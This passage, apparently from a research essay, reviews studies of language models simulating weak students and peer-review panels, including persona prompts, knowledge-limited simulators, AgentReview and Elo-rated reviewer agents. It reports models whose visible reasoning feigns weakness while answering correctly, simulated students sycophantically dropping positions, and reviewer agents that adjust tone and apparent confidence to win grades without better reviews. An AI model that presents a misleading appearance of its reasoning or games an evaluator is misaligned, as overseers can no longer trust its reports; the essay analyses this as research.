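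Six models then took the test in place of the 1,198 children in the target half, with each simulated child getting the same questions as a real one. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and warned that the student "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. More capable models were further from the children's scores. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% against 95.8% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5% against 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These differences are small compared with the gap of almost 30 points between every model and the children. Prompting two of the models entirely in Norwegian barely changed their scores.

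A simulation should also reproduce the spread of scores, since some children read much better than others. Balog and Bakken measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average, *M*:

*JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)*

*KL(P‖M)* is the sum, over all possible scores, of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*). If a child is picked at random from a group with equal numbers of real and simulated children, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the child's score alone gives about whether the child is real. At 0 the score gives no information, and at 1 it always identifies whether the child is real or simulated.

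The divergence between two halves of the real children was 0.006, while the models' divergence from the children ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing had a divergence of 0.518, closer to the children than any model, even though its average of 37.8% was further from the children's average than any model's.

Luck explains this result. Over 30 questions, chance alone gives a guesser's scores a standard deviation of about nine points, so lucky guessers score as well as some of the weaker readers. A simulated child who gets 98.5% of questions right has a standard deviation of only about two points, so nearly all such children score above 90%, where few real children do. The guesser does better because its scores overlap slightly with those of real children, but that doesn't make it a good model of a child.

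The guesser also did better than the models on a stricter measure. Balog and Bakken correlated the share of real children who got each question right with the share of simulated children who did. The correlation was 0.409 for the guesser and between 0.241 and 0.326 for the six models, compared with 0.895 for the other half of the real children. Since a guesser can't judge difficulty, its correlation probably comes from question format. It gets half of the true-or-false questions right and almost none of the checkbox questions, which the children also found hardest. If so, the models' few mistakes matched the children's less well than question format alone would.

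### Asking for a weaker student

"Typical" may be too mild an instruction. Balog and Bakken gave two models a more explicit prompt, which described the student as a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. The prompt had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the children's average, but because the prompt gave it a target score, this shows only that it followed the instruction.

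Exams for older students gave similar results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models answer questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. Each model answered as a weak, a medium and a strong student, and with no persona. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and not always in the expected direction. Going by the published accuracies, the weak persona lowered the score in 47 of 84 comparisons, raised it in 35 and left it unchanged in two. GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student on all four sets of questions. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the questions that people found hardest.

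They deliberately put little in their prompts about what a weak student does, to see how the models would interpret the idea. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave a detailed description instead. Its weak student makes careless slips in arithmetic, counts on fingers, gives up easily and gets anxious, and the prompt told the models to make realistic mistakes of these kinds. Seven models answered 100 school maths problems three times. In one version, each model also reviewed its own answer and revised it to fit the persona better.

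| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A detailed prompt can lower accuracy considerably in some models, but the drop was easily reversed. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues added a racial background to the persona, Claude's revised score rose from 27% back to around 90%, whichever of three backgrounds they used. Giving a skimmer persona a job, a nationality and a temper might weaken the skimming in the same way.

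The row for o1 is the clearest case of a model sounding like a weak student without performing like one. Another model compared o1's reasoning as a weak student with its reasoning as a strong one, and rated the contrast at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. As the weak student, o1 hesitated and made slips, then corrected them and got the problem right, so a researcher who read only the working would have thought the persona had succeeded.

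### When a model does get things wrong

A newer experiment had more success in making models act as if they lacked particular skills. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of the maths skills a student had kept and those the student lacked. Neither instructions nor examples worked well alone, but combining them worked much better. The mismatch between the requested and actual pattern of skills, where 0 is perfect, fell from about 0.5 to 0.08 for grade 4 and 0.12 for grade 5. Claude did best. It kept only 7.6% of its normal accuracy on the grade 4 skills it was supposed to lack and 16.2% on the grade 5 ones, while its accuracy on other skills stayed close to normal.

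This shows that a prompt can lower a model's performance in one area without affecting others, but I don't think it shows simulated ignorance. Every question had four options, so a student who knew nothing and guessed would get about 25% right. Claude got far fewer, and on grade 4 fractions it got none. A model generally has to identify the right answer and avoid it to be wrong that reliably. Real misconceptions can push children below 25% on particular questions, when one wrong option is tempting, but are very unlikely to push them to zero across a whole topic.

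The benchmark encourages this, because its perfect student gets every question on a missing skill wrong. A student who had half the skills and guessed on questions requiring the rest would have a mismatch of about 0.18, worse than the prompted models. Apartsin and colleagues told the models to make consistent mistakes and did not compare those mistakes with real pupils' answers. They say that matching a list of skills is not the same as realism.

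Where researchers have compared models' mistakes with those of real students, the mistakes match poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real online maths lessons and had models write the student's next message. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error about 2% of the time. Giving it a summary of what the student did in that lesson, including the errors, raised this to only 19%. A small Llama model trained on other students' real messages reached 8% without a summary. It also wrote more like the students, whose messages averaged four words.

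Simulated students also give up their misconceptions too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave seven models a wrong answer to defend, then sent feedback that addressed the student's misconception, addressed a different one, or only marked the answer as wrong. A student with a real misconception should respond most to feedback that addresses it. The models switched to a correct answer at high and nearly equal rates in all three cases, so the feedback seems to have prompted them to give an answer they already had.

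Newer models may be better at pretending not to know something. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) took practice conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils in which the pupil had shown knowledge it was not supposed to have, and put the same teacher questions to five model configurations. The more capable models generally revealed such knowledge less often, the reverse of what Balog and Bakken found. A difference between the tasks may explain this. The pupils in Xu et al. had an explicit profile of what they knew and which mistakes they made, and better models are better at following a profile. Balog and Bakken's Norwegian fifth-grader had no such profile, so the model had to work out what a child would miss. In Xu et al.'s conversations, higher reasoning effort did not help, and it made GPT-5.5 slightly worse.

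The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-5.3, because Xu and colleagues chose cases that it had already failed, and another model would tend to look better on them. A second result is less open to this objection because it compares GPT-5.3 with itself. The model slipped in 62% of the subtraction cases when it received only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also received the earlier conversation, depending on how Xu and colleagues presented that conversation. A persona that stays ignorant in a one-question test may therefore not stay ignorant through a discussion.

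### Taking the text away

The alternative to asking the model to pretend is to control what it can use. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a limit the "epistemic boundary". It specifies which concepts, strategies and resources a simulated learner can draw on at a given moment.

Balog and Bakken built a boundary for reading and called it the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. It works in two stages:

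1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it, without answering anything.
2. The software removes the text. The model then answers the question from its list of facts.

In the single-reading version, the model lists up to four facts before it sees the question, like a child who reads once and answers from memory. In the scanning version, it sees the question first and picks out up to two facts that seem relevant. The limit of four comes from research on working memory, which estimates that adults can hold about four items and children the same number or fewer. Balog and Bakken did not tune the limit to the children's answers, since tuning would itself have produced part of any match with them.

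The table shows results for the two models that went through the most checks, Llama 3.3 70B first and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite second. In the "spoiled" version, a program randomly changed correct answers from the ordinary fifth-grader prompt to wrong ones until the average score matched the children's.

| Version | Gap in average accuracy | Divergence of scores | Correlation with question difficulty |
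|---|---|---|---|
| Other real children | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Fifth-grader prompt | 0.279 / 0.285 | 0.679 / 0.713 | 0.241 / 0.290 |
| Told to get about two in three right | 0.277 / 0.073 | 0.661 / 0.106 | 0.220 / 0.340 |
| Answers spoiled at random | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.102 / 0.093 | 0.216 / 0.266 |
| Single reading, four facts | 0.037 / 0.031 | 0.093 / 0.086 | 0.301 / 0.304 |
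| Scanning, two facts | 0.238 / 0.238 | 0.475 / 0.470 | 0.455 / 0.454 |

Single reading cut the accuracy gap between the models and the children from about 28 points to between three and four, and brought the spread of scores much closer to the children's. It helped all six models, though GPT-5.4 was still 13 points away. Taking the text away is clearly a better way to lower performance to a child's level than asking a model to perform like a child.

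It is less clear that the simulated children fail in the same way as real ones. Balog and Bakken write that random spoiling does not reproduce the children's spread of scores, but by their own figures it comes nearly as close as single reading does. Single reading's advantage is in matching which questions children get wrong, but even there it is only modestly better than random spoiling and no better than guessing. Scanning beats guessing on the correlation in the table, but its accuracy is 24 points too high. On rank correlation, neither version beats guessing for these two models. So the simulator can match how many questions children miss or, to a limited extent, which ones, but no single version does both.

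In another check, the model listed twelve facts and the software kept four at random. The results were about as good as when the model chose the four itself. The number of facts the simulated child retained therefore seems to matter more than which ones, although the model had picked out all twelve. A real ten-year-old might remember a funny detail and miss the point of the story. Balog and Bakken accept this and claim only that limiting the amount of information improves the match, not that their simulator reads like a child. The simulator also cannot get tired or bored, which probably matters most for a skimming reviewer.

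Other researchers decide the error before the model writes anything. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), a program draws the outcome from a map of what the student has and has not mastered. With ordinary prompts, three models stayed within 14 percentage points of their best SAT algebra score for every student profile. With the map, their accuracy followed the profile. One comparison method had nearly the same error rate as the map, and the two could be distinguished only by where their errors fell. *PS²* (2026) trains a model to be a weak student, using conceptual and procedural mistakes generated with another prompt. The weakness therefore comes from training as well as instruction, but the training used no real students' answers, so the mistakes are still model-generated guesses at what students get wrong.

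### Hiding what a reviewer would not know

Children's reading tests supply everything a reader needs, but reviewers also use what they already know. A bluffer lacks that knowledge and hides the gap. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limits the knowledge of simulated reviewers who judge research ideas. Its software first searches the scholarly literature, the web and code repositories for material related to an idea. Each reviewer persona has an academic background, reviewing habits and a level of familiarity with each of the three sources. The software then randomly hides search results from each reviewer according to those levels, so a reviewer who rarely looks at code sees fewer results from code repositories.

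Five personas, picked at random, score every idea, and another agent combines their reviews into a verdict. On 217 ideas from ICLR and NeurIPS submissions, these verdicts matched the conference's decision to accept or reject 75.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the best rival system and 63.6% for rejecting everything. The system did markedly worse without personas, but that test removed the personas as a whole, so the gain might come from their varied backgrounds rather than from the hidden results. The system also ranked ideas worse with a single persona than with none.

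Hiding search results also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Qiao and colleagues let each reviewer use that knowledge as well as the search results, so a review may still draw on a paper that the software has hidden. Random hiding also leaves different gaps from those of a human reviewer. A reviewer from a neighbouring field has read most of their own field and perhaps nothing in the one that matters for the paper, so they may praise an idea as new when others published it years ago. Hiding a random 40% of the literature doesn't reproduce that pattern. Nobody measured the familiarity levels in real reviewers, so the system cannot show how ignorance affects human reviewing.

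### What a skimming reviewer would need

A skimming reviewer built on the same principle would get only part of the paper. The software might give the model the abstract, the figures and the first few pages, have it take brief notes, then remove the text and request a review based on the notes. A bluffer would get the same partial paper and an instruction to sound authoritative, so it would express more confidence than its reading justified. The papers would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might remember the parts it was not given.

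Researchers could then have the model review the full paper and the cut paper, each with and without the skimmer prompt. If the prompt shortens reviews and lowers scores on the full paper, but only the cut makes the model miss planted errors that the no-persona baseline catches, then the prompt makes the model sound careless without making it overlook errors as a skimmer would.

The hard part of simulating a skimmer is deciding what to cut from the paper. Balog and Bakken could base their limit on decades of memory research, but there is no comparable figure for how much of a paper a hurried reviewer reads. The late reviews at NeurIPS 2014 and the planted errors that BMJ reviewers missed don't show which pages the reviewers read.

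Showing the model only the first few pages of a paper may be the wrong way to simulate skimming. A student may read the introduction with care and never reach the experiments, and cutting everything after page three would imitate that fairly well. It would imitate an experienced reviewer badly, because a reviewer in a hurry may go straight to the main results table and notice within a minute that an obvious comparison is missing.

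Researchers need data on human skimming to set the limit. A conference could ask consenting reviewers to read in a viewer that logs which pages they open and for how long, or researchers could track readers' eyes in a laboratory. Either could plant errors at known places in the papers. Data from one group of reviewers would be used to set the limit. A second group would be used to test whether people who read that much miss the same errors as the simulated skimmer and give similar scores. Without the second group, a researcher could produce almost any rate of missed errors by changing the limit, and the result would be as circular as that of a critic whose prompt specifies how many points to take off.

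## Conformity, prestige and strategy in simulated review panels

Researchers can test a critic or skimmer persona one review at a time, but to test conformity they need a panel whose reviewers read one another's opinions. Human panels provide a fairly clear benchmark for simulated ones. Their scores converge during discussion, and reviewers tend to favour famous authors, but randomised trials have found little sign that reviewers follow whoever speaks first or cling to their first impressions.

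### How AgentReview runs a conference

AgentReview, from 2024, was the first simulation to have language models act out the whole review process. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 for every role and 523 real ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023, about two thirds of them rejected by the conference. Each paper goes through five phases:

1. Three reviewers read the paper separately, and each writes a review with a score from 1 to 10.
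2. An author agent answers the reviews.
3. The area chair opens a discussion, and the reviewers update their reviews and scores.
4. The area chair writes a meta-review that weighs everything so far.
5. The area chair takes the papers in batches of ten and accepts three or four from each, to match ICLR's average acceptance rate of 32%.

The experiments vary reviewers' commitment, intention and knowledge, usually by giving a persona to one of the three reviewers on a panel. Where they could, Jin and colleagues generated new text only for that reviewer and reused the others' first reviews from the no-persona baseline. They could then see what changed when, for example, one reviewer was careless and the other first reviews stayed the same. No real conference could arrange such a comparison. The experiments cost about $2,780 in total.

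Jin and colleagues compared the simulated reviewers' comments with real ones, but not their scores or decisions, arguing that human reviewers vary too much for a fair comparison. For 100 papers, they had the model give four reasons and used software to match these with points from the human reviews. At least two reasons matched in 90% of papers, at least three in 77%, and all four in 39%.

This overlap is decent evidence that the simulated reviews raise realistic points. But requests for more baselines or clearer writing would match something in the human reviews of most papers, and GPT-4 may have seen some of these reviews in training, because ICLR publishes them. The overlap is also evidence only about what reviewers notice, and most of the paper's conclusions are about how reviewers influence each other.

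### Low scores, before and after anyone speaks

The irresponsible persona writes hasty, superficial reviews, dislikes discussion and may "fail to recognize novel contributions". A reviewer who misses a paper's contributions will score it lower, so the prompt nearly determines the result. A single irresponsible reviewer gave papers an average of 4.14 at first, while baseline reviewers gave 5.05. The best human evidence on haste suggests the opposite effect. Late reviews at NeurIPS 2014 were slightly generous, and Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found the same small tendency among the last reviewers to submit at ICLR 2024 and 2025.

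The malicious persona is harsh and "often aims more at rejection than constructive critique". The average final score falls from 5.11 with no malicious reviewers to 3.36 with three. Jin and colleagues link the low scores to conflict theory, in which reviewers mark down papers that compete with their own. But the persona has no papers or rivals, and its prompt mentions neither, so the simulation shows how harsh reviewers affect a panel's scores regardless of why they are harsh.

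The table gives average scores before and after discussion.

| Panel | Persona reviewers | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No personas | – | 5.05 → 5.11 |
| One irresponsible | 4.14 → 4.42 | 5.06 → 5.02 |
| Two irresponsible | 4.55 → 4.54 | 5.26 → 5.01 |
| Three irresponsible | 4.59 → 4.68 | – |
| One malicious | 3.13 → 3.25 | 5.07 → 4.93 |
| Two malicious | 3.50 → 3.49 | 5.21 → 5.11 |
| Three malicious | 3.53 → 3.36 | – |

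Three malicious reviewers give an average score of 3.53 before any of them has read another review. About 87% of the drop from the baseline's final score to theirs therefore comes from the prompt itself. The rest might come from social influence.

Jin and colleagues interpret that remainder as an echo chamber, because a lone malicious reviewer becomes slightly milder in discussion while three together become harsher. This effect could be informative because the prompt doesn't specify it, but it is small, and three irresponsible reviewers become more generous instead.

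The first scores have a more basic problem. Reviewers write them alone, so a malicious reviewer's average should be the same whoever else is on the panel. Instead, it ranges from 3.13 to 3.53, and the irresponsible reviewer's ranges from 4.14 to 4.59. With 523 papers, chance should move these averages by only about 0.05. The runs or the reviewers' places on the panel must have differed in some way that Jin and colleagues do not report, and this difference had a larger effect than any of the social influences they describe, which range from 0.04 to 0.28 points.

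The same problem affects the evidence that bad reviewers lower good reviewers' scores. With two irresponsible colleagues, the remaining normal reviewer's score fell by 0.25, the largest such effect in the study. But that reviewer had started unusually high, at 5.26, and ended only 0.1 below the baseline's final average. With two malicious colleagues, the normal reviewer ended at 5.11, the same as the baseline's final average. Adding a second malicious reviewer also lowered the others' scores less than adding the first did, which doesn't fit a spreading influence. The study lacks a comparison with how far the same reviewer's scores move when both colleagues are normal.

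### Is the convergence conformity?

Jin and colleagues report that the standard deviation of scores falls by 27.2% after discussion, from 0.224 to 0.163 on a ten-point scale in the baseline, and they attribute the fall to pressure to conform. They do not define this standard deviation, but it is almost certainly the spread among the three reviewers of one paper, because individual baseline scores have a much larger standard deviation overall, 0.623.

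Stelmakh and colleagues measured the same thing in the ICML 2020 trial. Kargaran and colleagues saved ICLR's scores from before and after the rebuttal period and used the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper as their measure.

| Reviewers | Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no persona | Standard deviation, scale 1–10 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 27% |
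| ICML 2020 | Standard deviation, scale 1–6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 20% |
| ICLR 2024 | Gap between two reviewers, scale 1–10 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 10% |
| ICLR 2025 | Gap between two reviewers, scale 1–10 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 9% |

The amounts are very different, even though the percentages are roughly similar. Three scores with a standard deviation of 0.224 differ by about 0.3 points on average, so ICLR's human reviewers started roughly five times as far apart as the simulated ones. After discussion, the human reviewers still disagreed far more than the simulated ones had at the start. The ICML figures exaggerate normal disagreement because the trial left out papers on which all reviewers had agreed. The ICLR figures include such papers, although ICLR's scale skipped some numbers, which widens the gaps a little.

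One likely cause of the conformity is the scoring instructions. In their public demo, Jin and colleagues tell reviewers not to give 7 or more before the rebuttal unless a paper is exceptional. More troubling, the description of a score of 5 reads, in part, "I can be persuaded if my co-reviewers think otherwise", and most simulated papers score about 5. The sample review printed in the paper follows the demo's format, so the experiments may have used the same instructions. If so, the typical reviewer had chosen a score that is defined as being willing to give way to colleagues, and some of the conformity would be compliance with the scoring guide.

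The baseline reviewers also had little real disagreement for social pressure to suppress. They are three runs of one model with one prompt, and they disagree only because the model picks its words partly at random. A human who gives a paper a 3 when a colleague gives it an 8 usually has a reason, and conforming would mean abandoning that judgment under pressure. When two runs happen to give 5 and 6, the difference doesn't reflect a judgment of that kind.

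Jin and colleagues add that scores converge most when a knowledgeable or responsible reviewer dominates the discussion, but their figures do not support this. The spread of scores falls by 42% with a knowledgeable reviewer and 46% with a responsible one, but by 54% with an unknowledgeable one.

None of the conditions separates the possible causes, because reviewers in the discussion phase respond to the authors' answers as well as to each other, and the condition without rebuttals removes the discussion too. The ICLR data have the same weakness. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of a change in score, but they warn that they had no control group of reviewers who could not see the other reviews. The experiment with invented scores for research proposals filled this gap for human reviewers. A simulation could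 fill it with one extra run in which each reviewer sees only the authors' answers.

The ICLR records offer a more specific benchmark for simulated panels than overall convergence. Disagreement fell by 41% to 48% on papers that became oral presentations, but by only 6% to 7% on rejected ones. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since a paper is more likely to become an oral if its most sceptical reviewer is persuaded. Even so, a simulated panel that converged equally on good and bad papers would fail to reproduce part of how human panels reach agreement.

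### One careless reviewer, shorter reviews

Jin and colleagues also report that one irresponsible reviewer makes the whole panel less committed. The average updated review shrank from 195.5 words to 159.0, a drop of 18.7%, although first reviews were about the same length with and without that reviewer. They connect this with "altruism fatigue", the weariness of volunteers who feel their work is unappreciated.

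The phrase "among all reviewers" suggests that the average includes the irresponsible reviewer. If it does, the other two could have written as much as before while the irresponsible one wrote about 86 words, which is quite plausible for a persona whose prompt says it dislikes discussion. The figure would show contagion only if the other two also wrote less, and the paper does not give their lengths separately.

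First reviews stayed long probably because the format required it. The demo's instructions ask for four reasons to reject, each with at least two supporting points "in painstaking details", so even a careless reviewer who follows them will look diligent. The simulation also did not vary fatigue, since no agent reviewed more papers or received less thanks than another. "Fatigue" is therefore the wrong name for an effect that was caused by a sentence in a prompt.

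Human reviewers can also be careless by staying silent, which the simulation cannot show because every reviewer in AgentReview submits an update on every paper, including those who dislike discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues report that about a fifth of the most positive reviewers at ICML 2020 never posted in the discussion, compared with about one in seven of the most negative, so silence tilts real discussions towards the critics.

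### How many decisions change anyway?

The study's most prominent figure, that reviewers' biases change 37.1% of decisions, comes from comparing the baseline's decisions with those of panels that include one malicious reviewer.

| Change to the baseline | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| One benign reviewer | 13.4% |
| No rebuttal or discussion | 13.9% |
| One responsible reviewer | 27.2% |
| One unknowledgeable reviewer | 30.2% |
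| One irresponsible reviewer | 31.0% |
| One knowledgeable reviewer | 32.1% |
| One malicious reviewer | 37.1% |
| Papers accepted at random | 43.5% |

The last row shows what two unrelated selections of 32% would produce. The knowledgeable reviewer changed slightly more decisions than the unknowledgeable one, and the responsible reviewer changed nearly as many as the irresponsible one, although the knowledgeable and responsible reviewers had almost the same average scores as the baseline. When most papers score about 5 and the area chair has to choose three or four out of ten, small random differences will decide many of the acceptances. Jin and colleagues did not run the baseline twice, so nobody knows how many decisions would differ between identical runs. The share of decisions changed was about five percentage points higher with a malicious reviewer than with a knowledgeable one, and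 only that excess might be an effect of bias.

### Rebuttals and anchoring

Skipping the rebuttal and the discussion changed only 13.9% of decisions. Jin and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be the reason, or that rebuttals may improve every paper by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the decisions unchanged. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

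A third explanation comes from the paper's list of limitations. The author agents cannot run new experiments, so they mostly promise improvements. It is reasonable for reviewers not to raise their scores for a promise, and in the paper's sample exchange the area chair notes that they "maintained their initial ratings" because there was no updated manuscript.

It is also unclear whether 13.9% is small. Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in ICLR's top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. If ICLR accepted exactly the top 30% by score, about 6% of all papers would lose a place and another 6% would gain one, so about 12% of decisions would change. The simulation's 13.9% is close to this, and anchoring is not needed to explain the match. The one direct trial on human reviewers found no evidence of anchoring.

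The scores match less well. Simulated reviewers raised their scores by 0.06 on average, whereas ICLR's rose by 0.28 in 2024 and 0.37 in 2025, even though at least three quarters of reviewers changed nothing. Scores have moved less at other conferences. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 1,193 of 12,154 reviews changed and that the average score moved by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Results vary even more between simulations, since the reviewers in *ReviewerToo* became far more lenient after reading rebuttals. How readily simulated reviewers change their scores seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

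A better test of anchoring would repeat the human trial with the frozen chart, using agents instead of people. This would cost very little, and human results already exist for comparison.

### Telling reviewers that an author is famous

To study prestige, Jin and colleagues told between one and three of the reviewers that certain papers had renowned and highly accomplished authors. Scores rose as more reviewers were told. The researchers then took papers that ICLR had actually rejected and compared the sets accepted with and without this information. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of papers accepted both times divided by the number accepted at least once. It was 0.364 with one informed reviewer, 0.154 with two and 0.008 with all three. Two random selections of 32% would have an index of about 0.19, so 0.008 is much too low to be noise, and it shows that papers with supposedly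 famous authors had displaced nearly all the others.

The better-known figure from this experiment is weaker evidence of prestige bias. When all three reviewers knew who wrote 10% of the papers, 27.7% of decisions changed. But the number of acceptances is roughly fixed, so each paper accepted because of its authors' fame displaces one other. Even if every paper by famous authors had moved from rejection to acceptance, that would account for changes in only about 20% of decisions. The rest probably reflects the same instability that led to 27.2% of decisions changing with one responsible reviewer.

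The prompt also contained a favourable judgement, "renowned and highly accomplished", which may cue a model to give a higher score. A human reviewer who sees only a name has to recognise it and form that judgement themselves.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, came closer to that situation and used no persona. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, which were too recent to be in their training data. Each paper appeared with no authors, with authors at highly ranked institutions, or with authors at invented institutions whose names suggested they were small. Average scores hardly differed across these conditions.

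| Model | No authors | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi had planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, and neither kind of affiliation detectably changed the odds that a model would find one.

These models seem to lack human reviewers' bias about university names, but they were also insensitive to nearly everything else. People gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Without figures, both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Models that barely distinguish clear rejections from clear acceptances could hardly be expected to respond to a university's name. With the ordinary prompt, they found 12.1% of the planted errors. A third agent, playing editor, agreed with the conference on 60.6% of verdicts. A rule that accepts any paper averaging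 6 or more agreed exactly as often, and with scores like these it accepts nearly everything.

The audit therefore provides little evidence about models that distinguish more sharply between papers in their scores, and both models it tested were well behind the newest by August 2026. It also tested institutions, not famous individuals, and an invented college is unfamiliar as well as low in prestige. Alharbi notes that earlier evaluations of other models had found affiliation bias. A useful next experiment would take one model whose scores separate papers clearly and give it the same papers with a bare affiliation, with a famous name, and with a sentence praising the author. If only the praise raised scores, the effect in AgentReview came mostly from the model treating such praise as a cue to score higher.

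### Reviewers with a rating to protect

Reviewers in AgentReview face no consequences for their reviews. In the January 2026 simulation by Huang and colleagues, reviewers carry a reputation from round to round. The six archetypes, from expert to skimmer, all run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and start with a rating of 1500. Each of the 30 rounds uses two ICLR 2025 papers, with three reviewers per paper. The reviewers write their reviews, read each other's and revise their own. An area chair then decides on the paper and grades each review.

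The ratings take their name from the Elo system used in chess:

*new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)*

*K* sets how far one game can move a rating. A player gains many points for beating a much stronger opponent, because the expected result was low, and almost none for beating a weak one. Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule: the reviewer with the best grade gains 100 points, the middle one keeps the same rating, and the worst loses 100, whatever their ratings were. Outranking two skimmers would therefore gain a reviewer as many points as outranking two experts, and ratings can keep drifting apart for as long as the simulation runs.

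The study compared three conditions. In the first, nobody sees the reviewers' ratings. In the second, the area chair sees them when deciding on papers. In the third, the area chair still sees them, and each reviewer sees their own. After each round in this condition, reviewers also update a short memory that helps them adjust their strategy to gain points. Decisions matched ICLR's in 55%, 67% and 70% of cases, respectively.

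Thirty rounds of two papers each give 60 decisions per condition. Huang and colleagues do not publish the counts, but all twelve of their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 figures are consistent with 60 papers, of which ICLR accepted 22. The rest of the table follows from those counts. As before, *d′* measures discrimination independently of how strict the verdicts are.

| Who sees the ratings | Correct decisions | Accuracy (95% interval) | Papers accepted | *d′* |
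|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 of 60 | 55% (42–67%) | 39 | 0.5 |
| Area chair | 40 of 60 | 67% (54–77%) | 36 | 1.2 |
| Area chair and reviewers | 42 of 60 | 70% (57–80%) | 24 | 1.0 |

The intervals overlap heavily. The first and last conditions differ by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 32. The identical number of true acceptances suggests that all three conditions used the same papers. If so, a paired comparison could be more sensitive, but the 15-point gain would be statistically significant only if almost no verdicts had changed beyond the minimum needed to produce the totals. The difference between 67% and 70% is two papers.

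Rejecting all 60 papers would have been right 63% of the time. The panel without visible ratings did worse than that, and the best panel beat it by four papers. Showing reviewers their ratings made the area chair much stricter, accepting 24 papers instead of 36, which accounts for the slightly higher accuracy. Measured by *d′*, the verdicts were no better at telling papers apart than when only the area chair saw the ratings. The claim that ratings improve decisions may be true, but 60 papers are too few to establish it.

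The expert had the highest rating in both conditions where anyone could see the ratings, and the skimmer lost points in all three conditions. Once reviewers could see their own ratings, the critic and the bluffer regained some of their lost points. Huang and colleagues report that these two mostly changed their tone, selectivity or confidence, and did not consistently write better reviews.

People might well do the same, since a reviewer graded on apparent rigour has an incentive to sound rigorous. But the agents could change little besides their tone, because they were instructed to follow their personas strictly and the memory could not override them. A human bluffer can respond to a bad grade by reading the whole paper, but an agent assigned to read only part of it cannot. Huang and colleagues also report no measure of effort or substance apart from the area chair's grades, so the contrast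 between style and quality rests on their reading of the reviews.

They describe the archetypes as common patterns in large collections of reviews and in earlier research on bias. They do not explain how they derived the six from those sources, or report checking whether human reviewers fall into them. The skimmer's low rating therefore shows only how one Gemini agent grades text that another was instructed to make superficial.

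They also left out author rebuttals, partly because AgentReview had found that rebuttals matter little in simulated review. Their design therefore relied on a weakly supported result from an earlier simulation, and neither that result nor the decision to omit rebuttals was based on human data.

### The case for simulating anyway

Defenders of these simulations can concede most of this. On the project's website, Jin and colleagues present AgentReview as a way to explore reviewers' biases and new review procedures. For the price of a laptop, researchers can simulate malicious reviewers on a thousand papers, an experiment no conference would run with real reviewers, and learn where to look for damage. On this view, the simulation produces hypotheses, which need only be worth testing.

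Malicious reviewers in AgentReview complained about lack of novelty nearly three times as often as benign ones, although their prompt does not mention novelty. The pattern seems plausible, since ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, already lets authors report reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without citing earlier work. But the ICLR data suggest that malicious reviewers may raise novelty more often because they give lower scores. Complaints about novelty and contribution were the weakness most strongly tied to a review's score, whoever wrote it. A fair test would ask whether hostile reviewers raise novelty more often than other reviewers who give equally low scores.

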